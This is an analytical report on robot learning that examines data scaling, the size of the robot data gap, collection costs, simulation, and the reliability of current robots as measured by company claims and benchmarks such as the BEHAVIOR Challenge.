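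Several of these curves measure how closely a policy predicts recorded movements, which is much easier to test than whether a robot can do the job. Prediction accuracy and robot performance don't always improve together. Lin and colleagues compared two ways of adapting their vision model to the bottle task. The one that needed less compute had a lower prediction error (0.0049 against 0.0060) but also a lower score on the real robot (0.72 against 0.90). When they doubled the number of training objects from 8 to 16, the prediction error rose even though the robot did slightly better.

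Prediction error can be a poor guide to whether a robot succeeds at a task. It averages over the whole movement, and for much of that movement the arm is travelling through empty air. A slip of a few millimetres hardly changes the average, but it can make the gripper knock an object away instead of picking it up. Some tasks can also be done in more than one way, so a policy that reaches around a cup on the opposite side from the person in the recording gets a large error even if it succeeds.

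Generalist AI reports that a higher prediction error can sometimes be useful. A model that produces several plausible movements predicts any particular recording less accurately, but it can be a better starting point for reinforcement learning because it has more movements to try.

Prediction error is still informative, because it closely tracked the robot's scores when Lin and colleagues varied places and objects together, and Zheng and colleagues found the same across the five amounts of video they tested. But completed tasks are stronger evidence that robots are useful, even when their curve is less smooth than the one for prediction error.

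Researchers also usually fit a curve on a few tasks for which the robot has at least some demonstrations, and the same curve may not apply to other tasks. For example, π0.5 had practised tidying dressers and spice racks in many rented homes, but its success rates in the new home were 25% and 32% until it received human video from there. The team deliberately chose tasks on which it struggled, so these scores aren't typical. Still, a curve fitted on familiar homes would have poorly predicted its performance in the new home.

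A scaling law also assumes a fixed training method, so it provides limited evidence about recursive self-improvement. Starting with a good vision model instead of an untrained one raised the bottle score from 0.03 to 0.90 with no extra demonstrations. Ai and colleagues found that π0.7 benefited from its most varied data only after they had labelled it for speed, quality and mistakes. Human researchers made both changes, and changes like these shift the whole scaling curve. At the median exponent Sartor and Thompson found, a new method that halved the error would have the same effect as using 24 times as much data, whether a person or an AI system invented it.

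## How much data robots need and how fast it is collected

The case for inventing better training methods is strongest if robot recordings stay scarce. The best-known measure of that scarcity is Goldberg's 100,000-year gap, which is the difference between two collections of data when both are expressed as time. The size of the gap depends heavily on how the data is converted.

### How Goldberg gets to 100,000 years

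Goldberg cites a 2024 post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence for the estimate that a person would need 100,000 years to get through a vision-language model's training data. Goldberg compares this with robot recordings that cover about one year and took slightly less than a year to collect. At that rate, he writes, a robot dataset the size of ChatGPT's would take 100,000 years to collect. He doesn't mean this as a forecast, since the rest of his editorial is about how to go faster.

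Goldberg doesn't print the conversion, but it is easy to reconstruct. Sawtell-Rickson (2026), in *The Scale of Robot Training*, assumes 1.3 tokens per word and a reader who manages 300 words a minute:

300 × 1.3 × 60 = 23,400 tokens an hour

Someone reading at that speed day and night for 100,000 years would read about 20 trillion tokens. This is consistent with Construction Physics' *How to Train Your Robot*, which puts the training data of the biggest models at tens of trillions of tokens.

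Goldberg does seem to count every hour of the day and night in a year, or about 8,766 hours. His editorial gives Ambi's recordings as 22 years, and the abstract of his talk *Igniting the Real Robot Revolution Requires Closing the “Data Gap”* (2025) gives them as 200,000 hours, which agree only if years are counted this way. The target is then about 876 million hours, and the one year of robot data is close to the 10,000 hours used to train π0.

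So the 100,000 years are years of reading and looking, and nobody has shown that an hour of reading is worth an hour of folding towels. It Can Think's *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* avoids reading time by counting tokens for both the language model and the robot. Llama 2, an older Meta language model, was trained on 2 trillion tokens. The essay assumes that a robot records ten camera frames a second, each worth one useful token, so one robot would need about 6,300 years to collect that many. It multiplies this by ten, because no robot does something informative every second, and rounds up to 70,000 years.

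The agreement with Goldberg is mostly luck. It Can Think's target has about a tenth as many tokens as the reconstruction above. The essay also counts each camera image as one token because most of the image repeats the previous one, though an image takes up hundreds of tokens in a real model. If 100 of those tokens were useful, the 6,300 years would shrink to 63.

### Levine's smaller estimate

In 2025, Patel asked Levine how his company's data compared with the data behind internet-trained models. Levine said the comparison was very hard, but that when his team last counted, the difference from the datasets used in multimodal training (training on images and text together) was a factor of 10 to 100. Goldberg's figure is 100,000, even though it comes from one of Levine's colleagues.

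The figures differ partly because Goldberg counts everything a vision-language model trains on, while Levine counts only the multimodal datasets, presumably leaving out most of the plain text. Levine also included his company's private data, which had probably grown since π0. The choice of unit may matter most. A robot that records from several cameras and logs up to 50 actions a second produces a lot of data per hour, so the gap looks smaller when measured in examples or bytes than in hours. Levine didn't name his unit, so the two figures can't be fully reconciled.

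He also warned that consecutive moments in a robot's recording are nearly identical, so the enormous files contain relatively little information. Text is much denser, he told Patel, because people write down only what they care about, whereas a camera pointed out of a window records the clouds in as much detail as the pedestrians.

Both estimates base the amount of data robots need on what language models needed, which Levine considered a reasonable guess. Robots might need less, because a policy built on a vision-language model already benefits from the 100,000 years of reading and doesn't have to relearn, for example, what a napkin is.

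### What companies have collected so far

Several companies have since gone far beyond one year of recordings. Generalist trained GEN-1, the successor to GEN-0, on half a million hours, and Dyna Robotics (2026) claims a million hours for DYNA-2. *The data gap that's holding back robotics* (Davison) describes a collection by the data supplier Scale AI, and *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (O'Shei, 2026) describes one by Nvidia.

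| Collection | Hours | Clock years | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 (2024) | 10,000 | 1 | Teleoperated robots |
| Scale AI, one year's work (Davison) | Over 100,000 | 11 | Teleoperated and autonomous robots |
| Ambi, over four years (Goldberg) | 200,000 | 23 | Robots sorting parcels |
| GEN-0, November 2025 (Generalist AI) | 270,000 | 31 | People wearing recording devices |
| GEN-1, April 2026 (Generalist) | Over 500,000 | 57 | People wearing recording devices |
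| DYNA-2, August 2026 (Dyna Robotics) | Over 1 million | 114 | First-person video of people |
| Human-1M, November 2026 (O'Shei) | 1 million, of which 100,000 are public | 114 | First-person video with head and hand tracking |

Measured in hours, the gap has shrunk from 100,000-fold to a little under 900-fold, based on totals reported by the companies themselves. But the largest collections contain people's movements, and Goldberg defines robot data as data that includes the robot's own motor commands. The gap has closed much less by that definition, which may be why he still used the old figure in January 2026, in *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap*.

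In November 2025 Generalist AI said it was adding over 10,000 hours a week and speeding up. Over the next five months its total grew by about 230,000 hours, or roughly 10,600 a week. That matches the stated rate but shows little acceleration, though the growth may have been larger because the company gave its new total only as "over" half a million. Micro1, which sells video of household chores, collects faster. *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future* (Yang, 2026) reports that about 4,000 people in 71 countries send it more than 160,000 hours a month, or about 37,000 a week. Micro1's head of robotics data thinks robots will probably need billions of hours.

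As an illustration, suppose the target really is 876 million hours. At a steady 10,000 hours a week, collecting them would take about 1,700 years. If the rate doubled every year, the first year would bring in 0.52 million hours, and the total in millions after n years would be

0.52 × (2ⁿ − 1)

which reaches 876 after about 11 years. A fleet of 100,000 robots working 20 hours a day would need only about 440 days, although somebody would first have to build 100,000 robots that are worth running for 20 hours a day.

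If data collection doubles every year, the roughness of Goldberg's figure hardly matters. Reaching the target would take seven and a half years instead of 11 if the true figure is ten times smaller, and 14 years if it is ten times larger. It is more doubtful that collection can keep doubling. By the eleventh year, the company would be collecting about 10 million hours a week, which would take about 250,000 people recording full-time, a very large but not impossible workforce.

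### What each kind of recording costs and leaves out

Teleoperation is the most expensive source, because every hour of data takes up a robot and a person. For *How to train your robot, over and over*, Christopher (2026) visited Encord, a San Francisco start-up that charges clients up to $1,000 for an hour of this data. One operator there can spend eight hours a day making robot arms pour a cup of coffee over and over. After hundreds of attempts he still often spills, and he deletes the attempts that fail. That may be a mistake, since the robot model π0.7 learned from failures once its developers had labelled them.

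Operators spill partly because they often can't feel what the robot is touching. But the data they record matches the robot's real abilities exactly, at least until the company changes the robot. *Pathways to Data Scaling Law of Robotics Foundation Model*, an essay from early 2025, points out that teleoperated recordings lose value with every new hardware design, and that robot companies were changing their designs quickly.

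The equipment for collecting robot data is getting cheaper. A start-up's undated Y Combinator listing prices a teleoperation robot at $40,000 or more, while PrismaX's *a year of robotics in 10 minutes* describes a complete recording station for under $4,000. Wages are harder to cut, although some companies already hire operators in Mexico and the Philippines.

Wearable grippers let people collect data without a robot. Generalist's version, which *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* calls "data hands", is a pair of pincers that people wear on their hands. They record small movements along with what the wearer sees. The wearer feels the object and works at a natural speed, while teleoperation tends to produce slow, hesitant movements. However, the recordings have no motor commands, and they suit robots with pincers better than robots with five fingers.

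Recording video takes only a phone and a head strap. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) describes a start-up that recruits gig workers to film physical work, and says three leading AI companies are among the start-up's customers. In May 2026, another start-up offered to clean any New York apartment for free if its cleaners could wear cameras in their caps.

Filming is a small part of the cost. An unnamed industry expert cited in EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) put filming at about 100 yuan an hour, plus 500 to 700 yuan to prepare the footage for training. At seven yuan to the dollar, filming and preparing 876 million hours would cost $75–100 billion. The same number of teleoperated hours would cost $876 billion at Encord's top price. The founder of another data company told Yang that only about half of what his contractors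 send in is usable, which could double the cost of filming.

Even good footage lacks forces and touch, as Brooks objected, and O'Shei notes that it also doesn't show the limits of a particular robot's motors. Nvidia's head and hand tracking does supply positions, which existing online video doesn't include. Goldberg puts all of YouTube at about 35,000 years of video, only a third of his target, and most of it doesn't show hands at work.

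Precise recordings are scarce. Noitom Robotics (2026) released 617.5 hours, including mirror-image copies, of people moving and handling objects, with markers tracked to less than a millimetre. This is less than Micro1 receives in three hours. Karl Pertsch, a co-author of the study in which people taught a robot to sort eggs, told Davison that human data is "not a silver bullet" and that fine control will take a large amount of robot data.

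### The simulation gap

Hours of practice are plentiful in simulation. Construction Physics reports that OpenAI trained a robotic hand to solve a Rubik's Cube with the equivalent of 13,000 years of simulated practice. That is 13% of Goldberg's 100,000 years, all used to learn a single skill.

Simulation lacks accuracy, especially where objects touch. When a gripper closes on an object, the points of contact keep shifting, both surfaces deform slightly, and friction depends on roughness too fine to see. A policy trained in a simulator learns whatever works there, including behaviours that depend on the simulator's errors. Those behaviours fail on a real robot, and the resulting loss of performance is called the simulation gap.

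A small amount of human data can greatly reduce the simulated practice a robot needs. Understanding AI describes a 2017 experiment in which researchers tried to train a simulated robot to hammer a nail. When they rewarded it only for finishing the job, it never learned, because random movements almost never drive in a nail. When they also rewarded each step, such as touching the hammer, it learned in 50 hours, but with an awkward grip that probably wouldn't have worked on a real hammer, partly because the simulator got friction wrong. With 25 human demonstrations, it learned in about six hours and had better technique.

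The usual remedy for inaccuracy is to vary friction and other conditions during practice, which works well for walking. The robotics company Skild trained a policy for the equivalent of 1,000 years, and it could control a four-legged robot even after engineers sawed its legs in half.

Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI tried the same approach on handling objects, using 5,704 hours of simulated movements in 94,200 scenes. The real robot could then do simple tasks with rigid objects, such as putting an apple on a plate. The team didn't attempt tasks that involve cloth, food, liquids or fitting one part into another, which all come up in a kitchen, and described these as open problems.

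Some researchers now train the simulator on video. In NVIDIA's *DreamGen* (2025), a humanoid learned 22 new behaviours from generated footage after people had teleoperated it through only one task. The Decoder's *Nvidia's DreamDojo is an open source world model for robot training* describes a later system that learned from 44,000 hours of first-person video and responds to a robot's motor commands. But these simulators still have to learn about contact from video, which doesn't record force.

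It Can Think combines the sources to argue that the data gap is manageable. It divides its 70,000 robot-years among 1,000 robots, then assumes that simulation cuts the remainder tenfold and human video cuts it tenfold again:

70,000 ÷ 1,000 ÷ 10 ÷ 10 = 0.7 years

According to the essay, the project would cost about a billion dollars, but the savings from simulation and video multiply only if robots learn different things from each. If the hard part of robotics is the contact between the gripper and the object, both sources are weak on that part, and 1,000 robots could still need most of the 70 years they would need without either source.

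### Why working fleets teach less than their hours suggest

More than four million industrial robots were operating in factories in 2023. If each runs for 20 hours a day, they produce Goldberg's 100,000 years of robot movement every 11 days. But most of that movement would be repetitions of the same tasks, such as welding car doors.

Survey statisticians have a formula that shows how quickly repetition loses its value. If N observations from one place resemble each other with correlation r, they carry as much information about the average as this many independent ones:

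N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × r)

If r is only 0.01, 1,000 recordings from one warehouse are worth about 91 independent ones, and 100,000 are worth about 100. But 100,000 recordings spread across 100 unrelated warehouses would be worth about 9,100. This is only an analogy, because training a robot isn't the same as estimating an average, but it fits the bottle-and-mug experiment, in which eight times as many demonstrations from the same places brought no improvement.

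Generalist AI also found in its own tests that the quality and diversity of data mattered more than its volume. Encord's coffee pourer rearranges the plates behind the coffee maker to make the data more varied.

Repetition is useful for finding rare mistakes. If Ambi's machines drop three parcels an hour, they will drop about 600,000 in 200,000 hours, far more than any laboratory could stage. A company can use these mistakes to make parcel sorting more reliable, but they are of little use for teaching a robot to make a bed.

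A fleet of robots doing varied work would supply the best data. It would also be the cheapest data because, as Pertsch told Davison, the value of the work would subsidise the recording. But robots need data before they are useful enough to deploy, which Deepak Pathak, Skild's chief executive, described to Understanding AI as a chicken-and-egg problem. Most of the human recordings in the table are attempts to get robots to that point. If they succeed, the important question is the one Levine raises, how much data a robot needs to start paid work, and the answer could be far below 876 million hours.

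### How fast robots learn, compared with people

The amount of data a robot needs for each new task has fallen quickly. GEN-0 did best with over 550 hours of recordings from its test tasks, while GEN-1 needed about one hour of robot data for each task on which Generalist reports 99% success. The tasks were different, so the drop is slightly smaller than it looks. In some direct comparisons, GEN-1 matched GEN-0 with a tenth of the task-specific data.

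Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, reports that a model can learn a short task from a single demonstration. Someone records a 3-to-12-second demonstration, such as opening a jar with hand-held grippers, and places it in the model's 30-second memory. The robot then tries the task with no further training. It succeeded 59% of the time on average across ten short tasks. After a very brief round of training on five minutes of recordings per task, or about 50 demonstrations, it succeeded 83% of the time. A demonstration recorded in a simulator could also work, though the model had never trained on simulated data.

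eWeek's *Watch Once, Learn Fast* points out that the single-example method doesn't change the model, so the robot hasn't permanently learned anything. The company also ran the tests itself, on tasks that take seconds. A person who has watched someone open a jar once would succeed far more than 59% of the time.

People do less well when they have to work through a machine. The experts who folded shirts with unfamiliar arms already had hundreds of hours of teleoperation experience, and Encord's operator still spills coffee after hundreds of attempts. Yet they all started with a lifetime's knowledge of how a shirt or a full cup behaves when it moves, which no robot has.

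The comparison depends heavily on whether that lifetime counts as training data. Levine told Patel that a teenager who learns to drive has had 16 years to learn about the world first, and that nobody would put a five-year-old behind the wheel. Dyna Robotics equates a million hours with 170 years of being awake, so a 16-year-old has been awake for about 94,000 hours. If those hours correspond to a robot's general training, the driving lessons correspond to GEN-1's one hour, and robots need about as much practice as people do for each new skill.

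Their general training is much less efficient than a person's, however. GEN-1 trained on more than five childhoods' worth of data and DYNA-2 on more than ten, yet neither can do what a teenager can in a kitchen. A child's hours are better training data in some ways, because they include touch and the results of the child's own choices. People may also learn more from the same data.

Erdil argues that genes pass on ways of learning, but little of what each person learns. This suggests that evolution should not be counted in the human total, though including it would make 876 million hours look small. On this view, childhood experience is the data, and evolution is comparable to the work of designing training methods, which researchers do for robots.

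A 16-year-old shows that general physical competence can come from less than a nine-thousandth of Goldberg's 876 million hours with the right learning method, but nobody knows what that method is. Collecting enough data for current methods would take about a decade under the doubling assumption. Companies can keep collecting it while human or automated researchers look for a method that could work with existing recordings.

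## What robots can do reliably today

Present methods need far more data than a child does, but they have already produced some robots that businesses pay for. In *Where Autonomy Works*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) reviewed 14 physical tasks in industry, homes and navigation to find out which ones robots can do dependably. For each task, they assessed the reliability, speed, cost and transfer of the robot that did it best, whether that was a humanoid, a fixed arm or a drone. They left out scripted and human-controlled robots, which include most of the robots now in factories.

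Rivière and Denain did not run trials of their own. They relied on company videos, research results, commercial deployments and interviews with roboticists, and gave each task one of five grades:

- Early research stage: robots have done only fragments of the task.
- Significant limits in lab: robots have shown individual skills, but under severe constraints.
- Validated in lab: robots have most of the necessary abilities and are reasonably reliable in controlled settings.
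- Pilot deployment: robots do the task in the real world, in a limited area or role.
- Production deployment: robots do the task commercially, with proven economic value and adequate safety and quality.

Their grades for ten of the tasks, from February 2026, show how uneven robots' abilities are:

| Task | Grade | What robots had done |
|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items in a warehouse | Production deployment | Over 99% reliability at close to human speed |
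| Inspecting pipes and cables underwater | Production deployment | Several years of commercial use |
| Delivering food | Pilot deployment | Real deliveries in small zones of a few cities |
| Handling packages on a conveyor belt | Validated in lab | About 95% accuracy for an hour, four times slower than a worker |
| Folding basic laundry | Validated in lab | 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans |
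| Tidying a bedroom | Validated in lab | Worked in unfamiliar homes, but often not at the first try |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | Different robots did parts of the job, but none did all of it |
| Connecting cables inside a PC | Significant limits in lab | Inserted rigid plugs within easy reach, at 27 seconds each |
| Cooking simple meals | Early research stage | Made a sandwich, but no pasta or salad |
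| Assembling IKEA furniture | Early research stage | Positioned planks while a person did the screwing |

The warehouse robots succeed partly because companies arrange the work around them. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, handles items ranging from books to bags of Skittles, but it works in an area without people and calls for help with items it can't manage. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than a person, but an employee has to bring it to the right container. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such systems are over 99% reliable, possibly 99.9%.

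Navigation works in much less orderly places because it tolerates small errors. A robot can be ten centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass.

Some grades depend on how Rivière and Denain defined the task. For cooking, they required a robot to learn new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations, which no robot had attempted. For the conveyor belt, they required robots to turn each package, spread out the plastic ones and move them between belts. Ambi's machines already sort parcels commercially, so the lower grade applies only to this harder version of the job.

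### Why transfer is the main bottleneck

Rivière and Denain conclude that poor transfer is the main obstacle to wider use of robots. Most demonstrations involve a robot fine-tuned on one task in one setting, and few companies show what happens when the setting changes. Warehouse robots can work without transfer because the owners control the surroundings, but household robots need it because people buy new pans and move the furniture, and nobody wants to retrain a robot each time.

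For this reason, some of the most impressive demos have little practical use. Physical Intelligence's robot can unlock a door with a key, which takes great precision. But it turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had trained on that particular lock. Google DeepMind used 2,000 demonstrations to train a robot to lace shoes, and it succeeded 70% of the time. On a messier version of the task, it succeeded 40% of the time, even with 3,000 demonstrations.

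Laundry and tidying are the main exceptions. Physical Intelligence's π0.6 folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home, and its predecessor π0.5 tidied bedrooms in homes not in its training data. But nobody had tested whether these robots could handle an unfamiliar appliance, dried-on food or a nearly full dishwasher.

Companies' videos don't show robots transferring skills. This is some evidence that the robots can't, because companies would want to show transfer if it worked, but it isn't proof. Physical Intelligence has since reported some transfer to unfamiliar kitchens with π0.7.

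Rivière and Denain worry less about speed. Robots typically take three to ten times as long as people, but they can work 20 hours a day. In that time, a robot that takes three times as long as a person would still do only about 83% of the work in a person's eight-hour shift, and one that takes ten times as long would do 25%. Speed matters less at home, where a robot can take all afternoon to do the laundry while the owner is out.

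### How small failure rates add up

Most useful jobs have many steps, so a robot that succeeds at each step 99% of the time can still fail often at the whole job. If a job has n steps, each succeeds with probability p, and any failure ruins the job, the chance of finishing is pⁿ. The table below gives this chance for a chore of 20 steps and for a day of 20 such chores, or 400 steps.

| Success per step | One chore (20 steps) | A day without a failure (400 steps) |
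|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | Almost 0% |
| 99% | 82% | 2% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 67% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 96% |

With a 99% success rate per step, the robot would finish about four chores in five. Its owner would have to deal with several failures a day, which might be more trouble than doing the chores.

Real robots can do better than this because some failures are reversible. Suppose a robot gets 99% of steps right and notices and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes. Its effective success rate is then 99.9% per step. Learning to recover from mistakes can therefore help as much as making ten times fewer of them. Recovery works well for laundry, where the robot can pick up a dropped towel and start again, but less well for cooking, where Rivière and Denain point out that timing makes many errors impossible to undo.

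### What companies' success rates cover

The highest published success rates come from companies testing their own robots. Generalist reports an average of 99% for GEN-1, which had about an hour of robot data for each task. Its predecessor, GEN-0, averaged 64%, and a version of GEN-0 without any general training averaged 19%. These averages match the three tasks for which Generalist gives separate figures:

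| Task | No general training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The headline comparison seems to rest on three repetitive jobs that Generalist chose. The Robot Report's *Generalist introduces GEN-1 general-purpose model for physical AI* (2026) attributes all the figures to the company and gives no outside measurements.

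Generalist also showed GEN-1 folding 86 T-shirts in a row, folding 200 boxes in a row and packing blocks 1,800 times in a row, all without human help. A robot with a true success rate of 99% would fold 200 boxes without a failure about one time in seven, so a company could produce such a video by filming several runs and choosing the best. The block-packing run is much stronger evidence, because a robot that failed 1% of the time would have almost no chance of succeeding 1,800 times in a row, even if the company filmed many runs.

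The rise from 64% to 99% took five months. In that time Generalist roughly doubled its training data, but it also added reinforcement learning, human guidance and new ways of running the model, so more data was not the only cause. The company acknowledges that GEN-1 did not reach 99% on every task tested, and that some jobs need a higher rate.

Dyna Robotics has more evidence from paying customers. It first tested a pair of robot arms on cloth napkins, which the arms had to take from a stack, fold four times and put in a bin. Pierce (2025) reports in *A Robot Learns How to Fold Napkins* that they folded more than 850 in 24 hours, with 99.4% success and at 60% of human speed. When Dyna announced the model, SiliconANGLE (2025) gave the total as more than 700 and described it as an internal test. At 850 a day, each napkin took about 1 minute 40 seconds. The 60% figure therefore implies that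 a person takes about a minute per napkin, which seems slow, so the comparison may overstate the robot's relative speed.

Rivière and Denain report that a Dyna robot folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and that 99% were good enough to accept. According to the German technology site heise online, Dyna's robots run for up to 16 hours a day in hotels and laundries. This is paid work, though towels are much more uniform than a family's clothes.

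In Dyna's newer results, the success rate depends heavily on whether success means finishing a task or finishing it to the customer's standard. According to a company press release carried by The Winchester Sun in August 2026, DYNA-1 and DYNA-2 both completed 99.9% of tasks, but DYNA-2's work met the customer's standard 1.55 times as often. DYNA-1's work therefore met the standard at most about 65% of the time, since DYNA-2's rate can't exceed 100%. At a customer's site for which neither model had specific training, 87% of DYNA-2's work was good enough, compared with 46% of DYNA-1's.

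Physical Intelligence's success with the Robot Olympics, Benjie Holson's list of household jobs, needs a similar qualification. The company's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports an average success rate of only 52%. Holson divided the jobs into five events, each with a bronze, silver and gold task. The company demonstrated the gold task in three events: going through a self-closing door, using a key and washing a greasy pan. In the other two, it managed silver by turning a sock inside out and using a dog-waste bag. Its grippers were physically unable to do the remaining gold tasks, and one was too wide for a shirt sleeve.

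On average the robots got 72% of the way through a task. A model without Physical Intelligence's general robot training got 9% of the way and never succeeded, so the general training helped. The company collected less than nine hours of data for most tasks and says it could have done more to raise the success rate, such as using the reinforcement learning it had used for espresso and laundry.

Holson conceded in Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* that he was wrong to think some of these jobs would need many-fingered hands. But he explains in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that a person first teleoperates the robot through each task hundreds of times. The Olympics therefore show that a company can quickly teach a robot a difficult new skill, but a robot that fails to wash the pan half the time is still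 well short of practical competence.

### Robots at work and robots in videos

Paid work is a better test than a demonstration because the company can't choose which attempts count. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that, using Physical Intelligence's models, Weave's laundry robot ran by itself 92% of the time and Ultra's robot packed 165 items an hour.

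A robot that still needs some help can save a lot of labour. At 92% autonomy, someone has to help for nearly five minutes in every hour, so one remote worker could in theory look after about 12 such robots. At the 96.4% Ultra reported for one shift, that rises to about 27, if Ultra measures autonomy the same way. In practice the number would be lower, because several robots may get stuck at once, as Waymo's cars did when the traffic lights went out.

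Humanoid robots have done less paid work than simpler machines. Agility Robotics' humanoid, Digit, has moved over 100,000 plastic crates under a paid contract with the logistics company GXO, according to *Humanoid Robotics Leaderboard Tracker (2026)* by New Market Pitch, which sells market research. Ambi's non-humanoid machines have sorted about a thousand times as many parcels.

New Market Pitch also says that two Chinese firms, Unitree and AgiBot, ship the most humanoids, but shipments are poor evidence of competence. Another Chinese company, MindOn, showed a Unitree robot watering plants, but Rivière and Denain noticed that it poured water onto the leaves and spilled some on the floor. The most impressive Chinese claim is from the battery maker CATL, which uses humanoids to plug connectors into battery packs. CATL claims 99% reliability at human speed, even though the connectors have flexible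 cables, which are difficult for robots to handle. If that is accurate, the robots are doing useful factory work, though it is still a single task in a prepared place.

Rivière and Denain found that most of the evidence on the best-known American humanoids comes from demonstrations. Figure's $130,000 robot handled packages on a conveyor belt in an uncut one-hour video. It has also loaded a dishwasher, added detergent and started the wash, although it did not handle forks or knives. Tesla's Optimus dropped a rubbish bag into an outdoor bin, but it did so inside a training warehouse and did not close the bag or take it out of an indoor bin first. 1X offers its Neo robot for $20,000, or $500 a month, but its video of Neo watering plants doesn't appear to show the robot acting autonomously.

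### Outside tests

Outside researchers can test a robot policy most easily when its developer releases it. The Penn PAL Lab's *Evaluating π0 in the Wild* describes a university team that installed a released version of π0 on its own robot arm and was "largely impressed". But such trials are hard to compare because every laboratory has different objects and lighting.

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) has volunteers at many laboratories compare pairs of policies on real robots without knowing which is which. By July 2026 the project had collected 10,783 attempts, according to Claru's *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026). It isn't entirely independent of the industry, since Levine and Pertsch of Physical Intelligence helped to create it. It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* also reports that some teams signed up as evaluators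 but often didn't finish the comparisons they were given, which could distort the rankings if they abandoned some kinds of comparison more than others.

RoboArena also only ranks policies against each other, so the best one could still be too unreliable to use. NVIDIA's simulated RoboLab test measures success rates, and its rankings closely follow RoboArena's. In one set of 420 trials, π0 succeeded 27 times (6%), and this leading policy of 2024 had fallen to 20th place. NVIDIA's own GR00T N1.6 succeeded 42 times (10%), and the policy in 17th place succeeded 112 times (27%).

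The BEHAVIOR Challenge, based at Stanford University, is more informative about housework. Policies control a simulated robot with two arms and a wheeled base as it does complete chores, such as making popcorn or clearing food from the table into the fridge. A chore counts as a success only if the robot meets every goal. The challenge also gives partial credit with a Q-score, so a robot that meets three of four goals gets 0.75.

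The winner of the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge completed only 12.4% of the chores and had a Q-score of 0.26 on arrangements the teams had not seen, according to its *Challenge Leaderboard*. This result is probably the source of the widely repeated figure from Stanford's AI Index that robots fail at about 88% of household tasks, which Ticong (2026) reported in April in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*.

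The winning team, Robot Learning Collective, examined why its robot failed. The chores took 6.6 minutes on average, but length alone was not a fundamental obstacle. The chores that the robot never completed usually had one step that required great precision, or a sequence slightly too complicated for it to follow. The training recordings also contained only successes. When the robot missed an object, it closed its gripper on nothing and often didn't try again. After the team added a simple rule that reopened a fully closed gripper, the robot recovered much more often.

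BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) doubled the number of chores to 100 and increased the number of simulated homes from three to seven. The organisers also cut the time limit from 2 to 1.5 times the average human time. Despite these changes, the runner-up completed 41.2% of chores and had a Q-score of 0.615 on the organisers' hidden tests. The challenge rules, updated in October, forbid teams from repeating a test and submitting the best result.

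*WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the method of the runner-up team, mostly from the Shenzhen company Intellifusion. The team adapted NVIDIA's Cosmos 3, a model that predicts future video as well as movements. They added a memory of the previous two seconds, a second model that estimates how much of the chore is done, and separate adjustments for picking, placing, opening and closing. They say they used no recursive self-improvement, but they don't explain exactly what they mean by the term.

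Another system did slightly better on the public version of the test. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports 454 successes in 1,000 attempts, with at least one success on 88 of the 100 chores. But the system's developers ran that test themselves, and their best single policy succeeded only 27.2% of the time.

The test is easier than real housework in two respects. The teams had 200 demonstrations of every chore, so the robot faced new arrangements of familiar chores but no unfamiliar ones. People also recorded those demonstrations in the same simulator used for the test, so the policies never have to transfer between simulation and the real world.

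### General AI models as robot controllers

The 2026 challenge also produced evidence for ameliakmichael's suggestion that a general model might control a robot directly. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes the ninth-place entry, which came from the previous year's winners. For 14 chores, the team replaced its learned policy with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model. Astra worked as a coding agent, using tools to observe the scene and move the robot, and began each attempt with a copy of its own earlier practice session. Its average Q-score on those chores was 0.639, compared with 0.108 for the learned policy.

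Larchenko and colleagues chose the 14 chores because Astra had already beaten their policy on them, so the comparison favours Astra. In a broader experiment described by He and colleagues, a group called SenseNova gave Astra written knowledge drawn from the demonstrations and had it attempt all 100 chores once each. Astra succeeded on 37%. With only one attempt per chore, that figure could easily be ten percentage points too high or too low, so Astra may be about as good as the runner-up's specialised policy.

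This seriously challenges the idea that better chatbots won't produce better robots, at least in simulation. But SenseNova was very slow. Its preparation and attempts took over 400 minutes and 70 million tokens per chore on average, while people took about six minutes to demonstrate one. The simulator also pauses while the model computes, whereas in a real kitchen a pan of milk would keep boiling.

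### How fast robots are improving

Few tests have stayed the same long enough to measure yearly progress, but folding a cardboard box allows one comparison. According to Generalist, π0 took about 34 seconds in 2024, and GEN-0 took about the same time on an identical box in November 2025. Physical Intelligence's π\*0.6 was no faster on a similar box that month. GEN-1 then cut the time to about 12 seconds in April 2026. Speed hardly changed for a year and then nearly tripled over the next five months, so an average rate of improvement is a poor guide to the next year.

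For complete chores, the best comparison on identical tasks comes from Larchenko and colleagues. Their policy's Q-score on the 50 chores from 2025 rose from 0.260 to 0.371 in a year. They used the same demonstrations of those chores and put most of their effort into training the policy for longer and more efficiently, so progress on these chores didn't require more robot data.

The leading results improved faster. The 2025 winner completed 12.4% of its chores and the 2026 runner-up completed 41.2%. The completion rate more than tripled, while the failure rate fell by about a third, from 87.6% to 58.8%. The two years had different chores and time limits, and two results can't establish a trend, but they show how much a forecast depends on whether it extends the rise in completions or the fall in failures.

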